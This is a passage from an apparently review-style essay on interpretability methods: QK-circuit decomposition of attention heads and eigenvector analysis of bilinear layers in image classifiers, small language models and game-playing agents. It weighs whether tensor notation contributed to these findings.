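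This is induction, but it uses meaning as well as exact matches. The earlier step also differs from the textbook account, because the heads that carried "Aunt" to "Sally" responded mainly to a first name on the query side and a title on the key side. Kamath and colleagues had not yet studied how position affects these heads, so the result doesn't exclude an ordinary previous-token mechanism.

Using the method, the team also unexpectedly found that when asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses some heads that attend when the colour fits the object and others that attend when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the first group and mostly negative for the second, so the test that Elhage and colleagues used for matching heads in 2021 still worked here.

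### Too many pairs and too many paths

If 100 features are active at each of two positions, each head has 10,000 feature pairs between them. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and read the largest, an approach they call somewhat brute force. An earlier project, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to reduce the number of pairs by training the features together with a mask that removes most of the interactions. Sorting also doesn't explain how tokens compete for attention in the softmax. The method gives the terms for every position, but a person has to work out which tokens lost attention and why.

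Another problem is that the number of paths from one feature to another through a chain of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each connection in the graph crosses only one attention layer. However, the resulting graphs are no longer exactly linear across MLP layers, as the team's earlier graphs were. Reconstruction errors can also hide the next step. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the team found that the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't trace how the model worked out which answer was correct.

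Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, stay closer to the original path expansion. They freeze the attention patterns and the activations inside the MLP layers, which makes the whole model additive for a given text. They then trace credit for a prediction backwards and label each step as going through a query, key or value. When listing paths, they drop contributions below a small threshold.

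On 100 prompts about names in GPT-2 small, this method recovered three connections known from path patching, each in at least 95 per cent of cases. One was the key connection from previous-token heads to induction heads, which *Talking Heads* had missed. But the method assigned a lot of credit to first-layer components even on prompts without the name task, so a large contribution doesn't imply a causal role in the task.

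### What a third index could add

For a single head, an attention score involves one query vector and one key vector, so a matrix is enough. A third index becomes useful when one considers several heads together. Stacking their QK circuits gives an array T_hij, where h is the head, and a CP decomposition would write it as

```
T_hij  =  Σ_r  c_hr u_ri v_rj
```

Each term has one query direction and one key direction, which all heads share, and c_hr measures how much head h uses them. This could help find a channel that several heads use, such as the one between the inhibition heads and the mover heads. Merullo and colleagues decomposed one head at a time and then compared the pieces. A CP decomposition is also often unique where singular vectors are not, which would help when singular values are nearly equal.

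Researchers have already decomposed this array, but to save parameters rather than to find circuits. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) used the decomposition to find a query and key space that the heads could share. *Tucker Attention* (2026) exploits redundancy across heads that is invisible when each head has its own matrices. The interpretability example in the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) is a bilinear MLP layer, not attention. Decomposing the heads jointly might reveal new circuits, but none of these papers tested that.

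### Verdict: restatement

Merullo and colleagues started from connections already found through path patching, then saw the channels in a plot of composition scores for separate pieces of the decomposed matrices. Kamath and colleagues used an equation to explain connections that their graphs had left unexplained.

The researchers used matrices for both decisive steps, a singular value decomposition and the expansion of a bilinear form. *Talking Heads* uses the ⊗ sign only for the ordinary outer product of two singular vectors. These teams reached their results without any tensor step.

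They do use the central idea of path expansion, which is to write a score as a sum and see which terms are large. That idea helped researchers make new findings in larger models, including the position channel and the heads that check whether a statement fits. Elhage and colleagues first presented the idea in tensor notation, but the notation did not contribute to these findings.

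## Bilinear layers in image classifiers: what the eigenvectors showed

The analyses of attention circuits left MLP layers out, froze their activations on one text, or trained a dictionary at every layer to get around them. A few researchers instead replaced the MLP's nonlinear function with a product of two linear functions of the input. The weights of such a bilinear layer define a three-index array, so the layer is a better test of the tensor formalism than attention, where every tensor decomposed into matrices.

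### Why an ordinary MLP resists analysis

A neuron in an ordinary MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that a neuron computes max(0, a + b − c), and we want to know how strongly a and b reinforce each other. One measure is the output with both switched on, minus the outputs with only one of them on, plus the output with neither:

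```
         both   only a   only b   neither   interaction
c = 0     2       1        1         0           0
c = 1     1       0        0         0           1
c = 2     0       0        0         0           0
```

The interaction between inputs a and b depends on input c. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, the interaction between two of them can depend on all the others, so a table of pairwise interactions can't describe what the neuron does.

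Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explained the difficulty differently. Any such layer can be written as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ is elementwise multiplication and m(x) is a vector of multipliers. For ReLU the multipliers are ones and zeros, but the only general way to find them is to run the layer and see which neurons are positive, so the rewriting explains nothing. In a bilinear layer, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), the multipliers are Wx, a linear function of the input. Each output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the weight for inputs a and b is the same whatever the value of a third input c.

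Sharkey traces bilinear layers to work from 2007 and 2016, and cites a 2020 comparison in which language models of about 120 million parameters did at least as well with them as with ReLU. Sharkey's contribution was to argue for using them to make networks interpretable. According to the paper's acknowledgements, conversations with Trenton Bricken prompted a search for layers that higher-order tensors could describe. This is unusually direct evidence that the formalism came before the choice of what to study.

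Sharkey also extended the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. The MLP applies W and V separately to the residual stream and multiplies the results. Because the stream has a direct part and an attention part, multiplying out gives four kinds of term, as it did for attention scores. When both factors come through attention heads, h and h′, Sharkey writes the two patterns as the product A^h A^h′. As a matrix product, this would mean that one head takes the other's output as input, which can't happen within a single layer. The MLP multiplies two averages taken at the same position i, so the term needs the numbers A^h_ij A^h′_ik, with three position indices. Explicit indices or a diagram would be safer here than matrix notation.

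The note contains no experiments. Sharkey suggested reading the largest entries of the array or applying a higher-order singular value decomposition to it.

### From the array to a symmetric matrix

Let r_k and s_k be the rows of W and V that belong to hidden neuron k. The neuron computes

(r_k · x)(s_k · x) = Σ_ij B_kij x_i x_j, where B_kij = r_ki s_kj.

The three-index array B contains one table of pairwise interactions per neuron. To study a particular output, such as the score for the digit 5, choose the direction u that corresponds to it, and let c_k be the weight with which neuron k contributes to that direction. Summing over the neurons gives

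output along u = xᵀ Q x, where Q = Σ_k c_k r_k s_kᵀ.

Since x_i x_j = x_j x_i, the output depends only on the sum Q_ij + Q_ji. Replacing Q with the symmetric matrix ½(Q + Qᵀ), called the interaction matrix, therefore leaves the output unchanged.

The smallest interesting case is a single neuron that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂. Here W = (1 0) and V = (0 1), so

```
Q = | 0  1 |      made symmetric:   | 0    1/2 |
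    | 0  0 |                        | 1/2  0   |
```

According to the spectral theorem, a real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length one. The output then becomes

xᵀ Q x = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)².

For x₁x₂ the eigenvalues are ½, along (1, 1)/√2, and −½, along (1, −1)/√2. The formula gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

and for the input (3, 2) this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The original matrix described an interaction between two inputs. In the new coordinates each direction interacts only with itself, and its eigenvalue shows how much it matters and whether it raises or lowers the output.

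Because of the square, reversing the sign of an eigenvector changes nothing, so when researchers plot one as an image in blue and red, the colours have no fixed meaning. An input that matches only the blue region or only the red region activates the eigenvector strongly, but one that matches both activates it weakly because the two cancel out.

### Strokes, edges and misleading eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), who credit Sharkey's note as their inspiration, tried this on small image classifiers in a workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*. They extended the work with two more co-authors, including Sharkey, in a conference paper, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025). They used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead.

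The main model in the conference paper maps the 784 pixels linearly to 512 numbers, applies a bilinear layer with 512 hidden neurons, and converts the result linearly into ten scores. Each digit has one output direction, so the whole array amounts to ten 512 × 512 interaction matrices. The researchers computed the eigenvectors of each matrix and used the weights of the first linear map to turn them back into images, all without input data.

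Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret, but they generally detected signs that the image is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where the stroke should be. For the digit 4, the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue responded to a pattern that would probably turn the 4 into a 9. For each of the four digits whose eigenvalues the paper prints, the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude is negative, so evidence against a digit is at least as prominent in the weights as evidence for it.

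The clothing classifier relied more on local edges, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. Edges suit eigenvectors because an eigenvector can give the two sides of an edge opposite signs. An image that is bright on only one side then activates the eigenvector, while an evenly bright image does not.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to explain single predictions. A badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 much less than 6 or 8. The model classified a 2 with a flat top and a steep stroke as a 7 because these features matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than they matched the curves that the eigenvectors for 2 respond to.

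A single eigenvector can be misleading on its own. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 had strokes with different slants in its positive and negative regions. Pearce and colleagues expected more such mixtures in other data. For example, if each digit occupied only one quarter of the image, they thought a single eigenvector would probably contain unrelated patterns for all four quarters. The eigenvectors for one digit must also be perpendicular to each other, even though the features a network has learned need not be.

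### How many eigenvectors the classifier needs

The workshop paper's models were 300 numbers wide, so each digit had up to 300 eigenvectors. Keeping only the ten for each digit with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. That leaves 100 squared terms across all ten digits, in place of 300 products of two dot products. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as the researchers kept more eigenvectors, which is good evidence that the size of an eigenvalue indicates how much its eigenvector matters.

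The conference paper repeated the test for widths from 30 to 1,000, with five training runs each. The first few eigenvectors gave very similar accuracy at every width. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between two models of the same size, where 1 means identical directions. Two random directions among 784 pixels would typically score about 0.04, but this is a weak baseline because any two pictures of a 3 overlap a good deal. The match was weaker between models of very different widths. The eigenvectors of a model 30 numbers wide had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.6 to their closest counterparts in a model ten times wider, although some pairs still looked alike.

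### Noise, weight decay and overfitting

Eigenvectors from models trained without precautions against overfitting looked much less tidy. They had large values on pixels near the border of the image, where digits rarely reach. A model can use these pixels to memorise a few odd training examples, so Pearce and colleagues treated the large values as a sign of overfitting.

Adding random noise to the training images removed the spots. The conference paper compares five models with increasing noise, up to a level at which digits are heavily distorted but still recognisable:

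| Noise in the training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 97.6% |
| low | 98.1% |
| ↓ | 98.1% |
| ↓ | 97.8% |
| highest | 97.2% |

A moderate amount of noise made the eigenvectors clearer and the classifier more accurate. The highest noise level gave the most digit-like eigenvectors but the lowest accuracy, so clearer eigenvectors don't always mean a more accurate classifier.

The workshop paper added noise before every layer, which raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. In the later experiments, noise inside the network had no measurable effect, so the benefit probably came from the noise in the images. Several other common remedies failed to remove the border spots. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made little difference even at high rates. Blurring or rotating the training images only blurred or broadened the spots. Shifting the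 images by up to seven pixels produced several eigenvectors for the same stroke in different places.

The conference paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the eigenvalues. According to the main text, more noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but the measurements in the appendix it cites show the opposite. They use the ratio (Σ|λ_i|)² / Σλ_i², which equals k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. Noise in the images raised this number, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. The appendix is more credible because it contains the measurement. For digit classifiers, then, the appearance of the eigenvectors reveals overfitting, but a simple count of large eigenvalues would not.

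### A task with a known answer

Judging whether a picture resembles part of a 5 is subjective. For a more objective test, Pearce and colleagues used a task from a 2023 challenge by Stephen Casper, who had trained a network on MNIST with a secret labelling rule and asked others to work out the rule. An image was labelled "true" if it resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture.

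Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, had already solved the challenge without tensors. Casper's network was convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the image, and had a layer of 200 neurons near the end. When they plotted this layer's activity in two dimensions, the images formed a V, with the "false" ones at its corner. They then generated images that strongly activate each neuron and found 48 neurons that detect the 1 and 31 that detect its negative. The other 121 did nothing useful. Their reconstructed rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images, but they needed the dataset, a hint that contained the target picture and a fair amount of trial and error.

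Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue, 0.19, was much larger than the rest, and the next largest was −0.04. Its eigenvector showed the target against a background of the opposite colour, so it responded to both the target and its negative. The smaller eigenvectors seemed to overfit the training images slightly and disappeared with stronger regularisation. Unlike in digit recognition, overfitting in this task showed up as extra eigenvalues.

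The result is an impressive demonstration but a less impressive comparison of methods, because Pearce and colleagues already knew the answer and their method doesn't work on Casper's original network. The task also suits a bilinear layer unusually well. In the rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered, the label depends on the dot product s between the image and a template. It is "false" if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762 and "true" otherwise, which is equivalent to checking whether (s + 12,533.5)² exceeds a threshold. One eigenvector supplies the s² term. Because the interval isn't centred on zero, the layer also needs linear and constant terms, which come from adding biases to Wx and Vx. This probably explains why biases helped the model greatly here, while the digit classifiers did just as well without them.

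### Adversarial patterns from the weights alone

An adversarial pattern is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find one by running the network many times and adjusting the pattern. Pearce and colleagues built theirs from the eigenvectors, without running the network.

Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one for the digit 3 to an image would also change the image's dot products with eigenvectors for other digits. If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), adding v₁ to an image raises its dot product with v₁ by 1 and with v₂ by 0.6. Adding the pattern m = (1, −0.75) instead raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, because v₁ · m = 1 and v₂ · m = 0. The researchers computed such patterns for ten leading eigenvectors at once, using a standard matrix operation called the pseudoinverse. The patterns no longer looked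 like digits, just as m no longer points along v₁.

In a model trained with noise, patterns based on the leading eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered accuracy significantly more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, and many of the errors were images misread as a 3. The researchers also successfully attacked a model trained without noise by changing only border pixels that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of images. This second attack confirms that the border spots affect the model's predictions and aren't just visual artifacts.

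### Decomposing the array without choosing an output

Once someone has chosen u, the rest is an eigenvalue problem for a symmetric matrix. Even the construction of that matrix needs no third index. If C is a diagonal matrix with the weights c_k on its diagonal, then

Q = ½(Wᵀ C V + Vᵀ C W).

A researcher who had never seen the array B could write this down directly from (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Both papers also describe a way to analyse the whole array without choosing u, and the conference paper applies it to a digit classifier. The researchers flattened each of the ten interaction matrices into a row, stacked the rows into a table, and computed its singular value decomposition. Each component pairs a set of weights, one per digit, with an interaction matrix shared by all ten digits. The main component separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one,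 chiefly 5. The next component separated digits by the direction of their top stroke.

These observations about the network are new because they concern what several digits have in common. But Pearce and colleagues did not find them much easier to interpret than the results for single digits, and hoped the method would be more useful with more output classes. The calculation also uses an ordinary ten-by-ten matrix, whose entries measure how similar each pair of interaction matrices is and whose eigenvectors are the weightings of the digits.

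A method that relied more on the three indices would look for patterns v_r that several digits share:

B = Σ_r c_r ⊗ v_r ⊗ v_r

In this form of the CP decomposition, c_r gives the weight of pattern r for each digit, and the patterns don't have to be perpendicular. This form might remove one of the limitations of eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues point out. They wrote B as a sum of this kind, but built it by combining the eigenvectors already found for each digit, which changes the coordinates without searching for patterns shared across digits.

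### What gradients and simpler fits would show

Neither paper compares the eigenvectors with gradient maps or with plots of the first-layer weights, two common ways of seeing what an image classifier responds to. The algebra settles part of the question. The gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx, or

2 Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x) v_i.

A gradient map therefore mixes the same eigenvectors in proportions that depend on the image. For x₁x₂, the gradient is (2, 3) at the input (3, 2) but (1, 5) at (5, 1). The second derivatives don't depend on the image and form the matrix 2Q. Standard software can calculate second derivatives, so a researcher could have obtained every interaction matrix by differentiating the network twice, without tensor notation. The simplification comes from the bilinear architecture rather than the notation, and the same method wouldn't work on a ReLU network, whose second derivatives are zero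 almost everywhere.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, trained an ordinary ReLU MLP with one hidden layer on MNIST and approximated its outputs with linear and quadratic functions. The quadratic approximation explained over 95 per cent of the variance, although they measured this on synthetic images with the same averages and correlations as the real digits. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 looked like a 3, so digit-like eigenvectors aren't limited to networks designed to be bilinear.

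The coefficients of the linear fit also looked like a 3, and did so earlier in training. Belrose and Rigg also took the singular value decomposition of those coefficients and removed the main directions from the test images. Removing four directions cut the original network's accuracy to below 50 per cent, and removing all ten cut it to near chance, though people could still read the digits. The linear coefficients form an ordinary matrix, which was enough here both to show the shape of a digit and to attack the network.

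Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, however, the linear fit described the network less and less well, while the quadratic fit stayed about as good as before. During this period the network was apparently learning to use pairs of pixels, which an interaction matrix can represent but a linear fit cannot.

Neuroscientists had used eigenvectors in this way long before. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, studied models of cells in the visual system, asking what kinds of image make a cell respond. An earlier project description, *Analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, gives the response as

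y(x) = ½ xᵀHx + fᵀx + c,

where x is an image. One of their methods was to examine the eigenvectors of H. Apart from the factor of ½, this is the same expression as a bilinear layer with biases and a fixed output direction, and they wrote it entirely with matrices and vectors.

### Verdict: explanatory use

Sharkey chose the bilinear layer while looking for layers that higher-order tensors could describe, before anyone had plotted an eigenvector from one. Pearce and colleagues later saw strokes, edges and border spots in plots of the eigenvectors.

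The tensor formalism contributed the array B, its contraction with an output direction, and the idea of decomposing B as a whole. But a one-line matrix formula for Q replaces the contraction, and B was decomposed by flattening it into a matrix and taking the singular value decomposition. The eigenvectors, truncation tests and adversarial patterns all came from ordinary matrix algebra.

Berkes and Wiskott had developed the same method of analysis without tensors, though they did not apply it to trained digit classifiers. Belrose and Rigg found similar patterns in a ReLU network, but this was not an independent discovery, because they took the interaction matrix from Pearce and colleagues and Rigg worked on both projects.

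The formalism did more here than restate a known result, because it led Sharkey to propose a different kind of network. It still falls short of working use, because the bilinear layer can be described just as briefly without it, as a layer whose every output is a quadratic function of its input. That description leads directly to the same symmetric matrices.

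## Bilinear layers in language models and game-playing agents

A digit classifier has ten outputs with obvious meanings, so it is easy to choose a direction to decompose. A language model also has meaningful outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, but its middle layers produce vectors that only later layers use. To decompose a middle layer, a researcher has to find output directions by some means other than the model's output labels.

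### One layer, starting from the next word

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem by training a one-layer transformer, so that the MLP's output is converted directly into next-token scores. The model had 22 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The MLP in such a model reads the current token's vector plus whatever the attention heads have added from earlier tokens. Let e_a and e_b be the embeddings of an earlier token a and the current token b, and let Q_c be the interaction matrix for the next token c. If a head attends to a with weight α, the MLP's score for c contains the term

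2α (W_OV e_a)ᵀ Q_c e_b.

This term depends on all three tokens together, so a bilinear MLP could in principle correct errors such as "keep … in bay", which a single attention head can't avoid.

In one head, 99 of the 100 largest terms for predicting a quotation mark as the next token consisted of a verb of speech followed by a comma or colon, as in "said,". Another head mostly handled closing the quotation. These rules are sensible but unsurprising for a collection of children's stories.

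The researchers also computed eigenvectors for the word "swim", after subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs to remove grammatical patterns that fit any verb. One eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. The strongest negative eigenvector suppressed "swim" when related words had already appeared, and other output words showed the same pattern. Pearce and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that these eigenvectors cancel crude predictions made by the attention heads. The strongest positive eigenvector responded to both "love to" and putting on clothes, the latter probably because "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

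The eigenvectors came from the weights, but the researchers worked out what they meant by looking for the text that activated them most.

### Directions from activations, interactions from weights

For the conference paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 33 million parameters on a cleaned version of the same stories. They used directions from sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder adds the features back together.

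They trained one autoencoder on the vectors entering an MLP and another on the vectors leaving it. Each dictionary had 2,048 features, of which 30 could be active at a time. Let e be the encoder direction of one output feature, and Q its interaction matrix. If the input is a sum of features f_b with strengths z_b, the output along e is

xᵀ Q x = Σ_b Σ_c z_b z_c (f_bᵀ Q f_c),

apart from whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With 30 active features there are 465 distinct pairs, counting each feature's pairing with itself. The paper writes the bracketed numbers for all output features at once as a three-index array, but for any one feature they form an ordinary matrix. The calculation closely resembles the feature pairs that Kamath and colleagues later used for attention scores, except that here both features in a pair come from the same position.

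Both sets of features came from the model's activity on a dataset, so the description in Pearce and colleagues' abstract of finding circuits "directly from the weights alone" is too strong for this model. They acknowledge this dependence on data among their limitations.

### A circuit for negation

The circuit they present in detail is in layer 4, where two output features have nearly opposite decoder directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both activate on words such as "not" and "never". One raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other raises those of negative words such as "bad" and "hurt".

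For the first of these features, the largest interactions were between features for negation words and features for sentiment. Features of the same kind interacted little, so the output feature needs both kinds, like an AND gate. Two eigenvalues of the interaction matrix, 0.62 and −0.66, were much larger in magnitude than the others.

A simplified calculation shows how two eigenvectors can produce an AND gate. Let s be the amount of sentiment in the input and n the amount of negation, and suppose that their directions are perpendicular and lie halfway between the two eigenvectors. The output is then

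0.31 (s + n)² − 0.33 (s − n)².

| Sentiment s | Negation n | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.32 |

Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. Both inputs together activate only the positive eigenvector. The resulting function is almost the product x₁x₂, the smallest example of a bilinear layer. The last row of the table also matches the real circuit, where negation's interaction with the one listed feature for the opposite sentiment had the opposite sign.

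The circuit's structure is clear, but it is hard to be sure which sentiment the circuit reverses, because Pearce and colleagues describe the same group of input features as negative in one paragraph and positive in the next.

They also say they cherry-picked this example. Even so, an approximation using only the two main eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 counting only cases where the feature was active. Squaring these correlations shows that the approximation accounts for about 44 and 58 per cent of the variation, respectively.

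More importantly, they report no intervention on the circuit. The algebra guarantees that the layer computes xᵀQx along the chosen direction, so the interactions are in the weights. Testing whether the model relies on them would require removing the two eigenvectors and checking whether the model still handles "not" correctly.

### How many features two eigenvectors can predict

To find out whether the negation feature was typical, the researchers approximated every output feature in one layer of each of three models, about two-thirds of the way through. The models were the six-layer story model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on the FineWeb dataset of web text.

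Counting only cases where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most features had a correlation above 0.75. Correlations were generally lower when the feature was inactive, so the approximation is better at predicting how strongly a feature activates than whether it activates at all.

The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

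| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The MLP's weights were identical in all five cases and only the directions changed, yet the average correlation more than tripled while the reconstruction error hardly moved. The directions learned from activations therefore matter a great deal here, because the same layer would have looked much harder to simplify with a poorly trained dictionary. A more hopeful reading is that longer training brings the features closer to the directions the layer actually uses. If so, the correlation could reveal differences in autoencoder quality that the reconstruction error misses.

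Data matters less once a researcher has chosen a direction. The matrix Q is then fixed and describes the layer's response to any input, including text unlike anything in the training set. Gradient-based analysis doesn't guarantee this. But if an autoencoder misses a feature, the researcher has no reason to look for the circuit behind it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a related criticism, grouping this work with methods that need to know the target behaviour in advance and don't give a global account of a model. This is slightly unfair to the survey of output features, which covered a whole dictionary, but it applies to the negation circuit.

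### Frontier models use a different layer

The main objection to all this is that the leading language models don't have bilinear layers. As Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, notes, they mostly use gated linear units, and gives Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as examples. A gated linear unit also multiplies two linear functions of its input, but first passes one of them through a nonlinear function:

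```
bilinear:   (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)
gated:      (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)
```

The most common version, SwiGLU, uses a smooth function called Swish for σ, while ReGLU uses ReLU. Queiruga points out that a ReGLU neuron is exactly quadratic whenever its gate is open, which makes ReGLU similar to a bilinear layer. But the input determines which gates are open, so no single interaction matrix describes a ReGLU layer.

Researchers who favour bilinear layers reply that these perform about as well. The main early evidence comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who trained models of equal size to fill in missing text. An ordinary ReLU layer reached a loss of 1.677, and a bilinear layer did better. Pearce and colleagues made a similar comparison on TinyStories, once with the same amount of data for each model and once with the same training time. Lower is better, and losses are comparable only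 within a row:

| Test | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing text (2020) | 1.648 | 1.645 | 1.636 |
| TinyStories, same data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| TinyStories, same time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

In the 2020 test, SwiGLU gave the correct token only about 1.2 per cent more probability than the bilinear layer did. In the stories test, the SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 per cent less training data.

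In a newer test with larger models, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed basically the same. When the attention was bilinear as well, instead of softmax, training took about 4 per cent more batches of data to reach the same loss. In earlier runs with smaller models, the variants had done much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for standard attention.

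The figures support the claim that bilinear layers are competitive at these sizes, but the models tested are far smaller than frontier models. Good performance also doesn't help anyone who wants to inspect an existing model. Researchers have tried to address that problem by converting the model, changing the activation function, or approximating the layer.

### Converting a trained model

The Swish function has an adjustable parameter β:

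Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

Swish multiplies its input x by sigmoid(βx), and SwiGLU normally uses β = 1. When β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so Swish halves its input and the layer becomes bilinear. Anyone with a trained SwiGLU model can therefore set β to zero, at once or gradually, and continue training until the other weights adjust.

Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. In the workshop version, both schedules reached the same loss. After 500 million tokens of further training, the bilinear model had a loss of 2.354 on held-out web text. The original model had a loss of 2.294 after it too had trained on some of the same kind of text, which makes it the fair comparison. The bilinear model therefore gave the correct token about 6 per cent less probability. In the conference paper, a slightly different schedule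 left a gap in loss of about 0.05.

The conversion used about one six-thousandth as many tokens as the original training. The researchers did not report any eigenvectors or circuits from the converted model, so the experiment shows that conversion is possible but does not reveal a mechanism. They also warned that it "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict". A circuit found in the converted model might not exist in the original, and they recommend using the bilinear model itself rather than treating it as a guide to the original.

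### A modified activation function

Abohwo and Mosen tried to keep the readable eigenvectors without giving up any performance. Their paper, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), introduces a function called Signed Quadratic Shrink, or SQS. With the settings they used, it is

σ(x) = (x − 0.01 sgn(x)) / (1 + 0.5|x|),

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. An input of 1 gives 0.66, an input of 10 gives about 1.67, and no input can give more than 2. The function keeps the sign of nearly every input but stops large values from growing without limit, which can make a purely quadratic layer hard to train.

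On digit and clothing images, the leading eigenvectors of SQS networks looked much like those of bilinear networks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. But because σ isn't linear, the eigenvectors of an SQS layer don't add up to its output, so they aren't an exact rewriting of the computation as they are in a bilinear layer. They describe the weights, but may not describe what the network does. The similarity makes it plausible that they do for digits, but a truncation test would be better evidence.

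Abohwo and Mosen also trained four-layer language models on TinyStories. The final losses were 1.9020 for SQS, 1.9042 for SwiGLU and 1.9065 for the bilinear layer. SQS had the lowest loss, but only by 0.0001 over a ReLU gate, and the gap it was meant to close was less than half a per cent in probability. Abohwo and Mosen did not publish eigenvectors from the language models, so the paper doesn't identify any linguistic mechanism.

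### Approximating an ordinary MLP

Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximations, which explained over 95 per cent of the variance for a small digit classifier, don't require any change to the network. The method assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, or a mixture of several. The inputs to each neuron's activation function are then normally distributed too, which allows Belrose and Rigg to calculate the best linear or quadratic fit with formulas instead of training. For a single ReLU neuron whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic fit is approximately

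ReLU(x) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x².

In a quadratic fit to ReLU, the linear part alone explains 73 per cent of the variance, and the full quadratic explains 97 per cent. A figure above 95 per cent for a whole network may therefore reflect the shape of ReLU as much as what the network has learned. The fit is also poor for unusual inputs. At x = −4, the quadratic gives about 1.4, while ReLU gives 0.

The formulas extend to gated linear units, so in theory the method could apply to the MLPs of current language models. The main obstacle is size. A quadratic function of 784 pixels has 307,720 products of pairs, and solving for their coefficients involves a table with about 95 billion entries. Even for digits, Belrose and Rigg had to start from a simplified solution and improve it by ordinary training. They left transformers to future work, so their method has not yet produced findings about language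 models. Their successful attack on the original classifier used the linear part of the approximation, so it isn't evidence that the quadratic eigenvectors matter to the network.

### Cheese in a maze

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) also applied the method to video game agents in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*. They replaced the nonlinear functions in a standard image-processing network with bilinear layers and trained the agents to play simple games by trial and error. The agents matched or sometimes beat a ReLU version in four games.

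A bilinear convolution applies the same pair of small filters at every position in the image and multiplies the results. Its interaction matrix therefore describes pairs of values within a small patch. The matrix's eigenvectors are small filters, which the researchers call eigenfilters.

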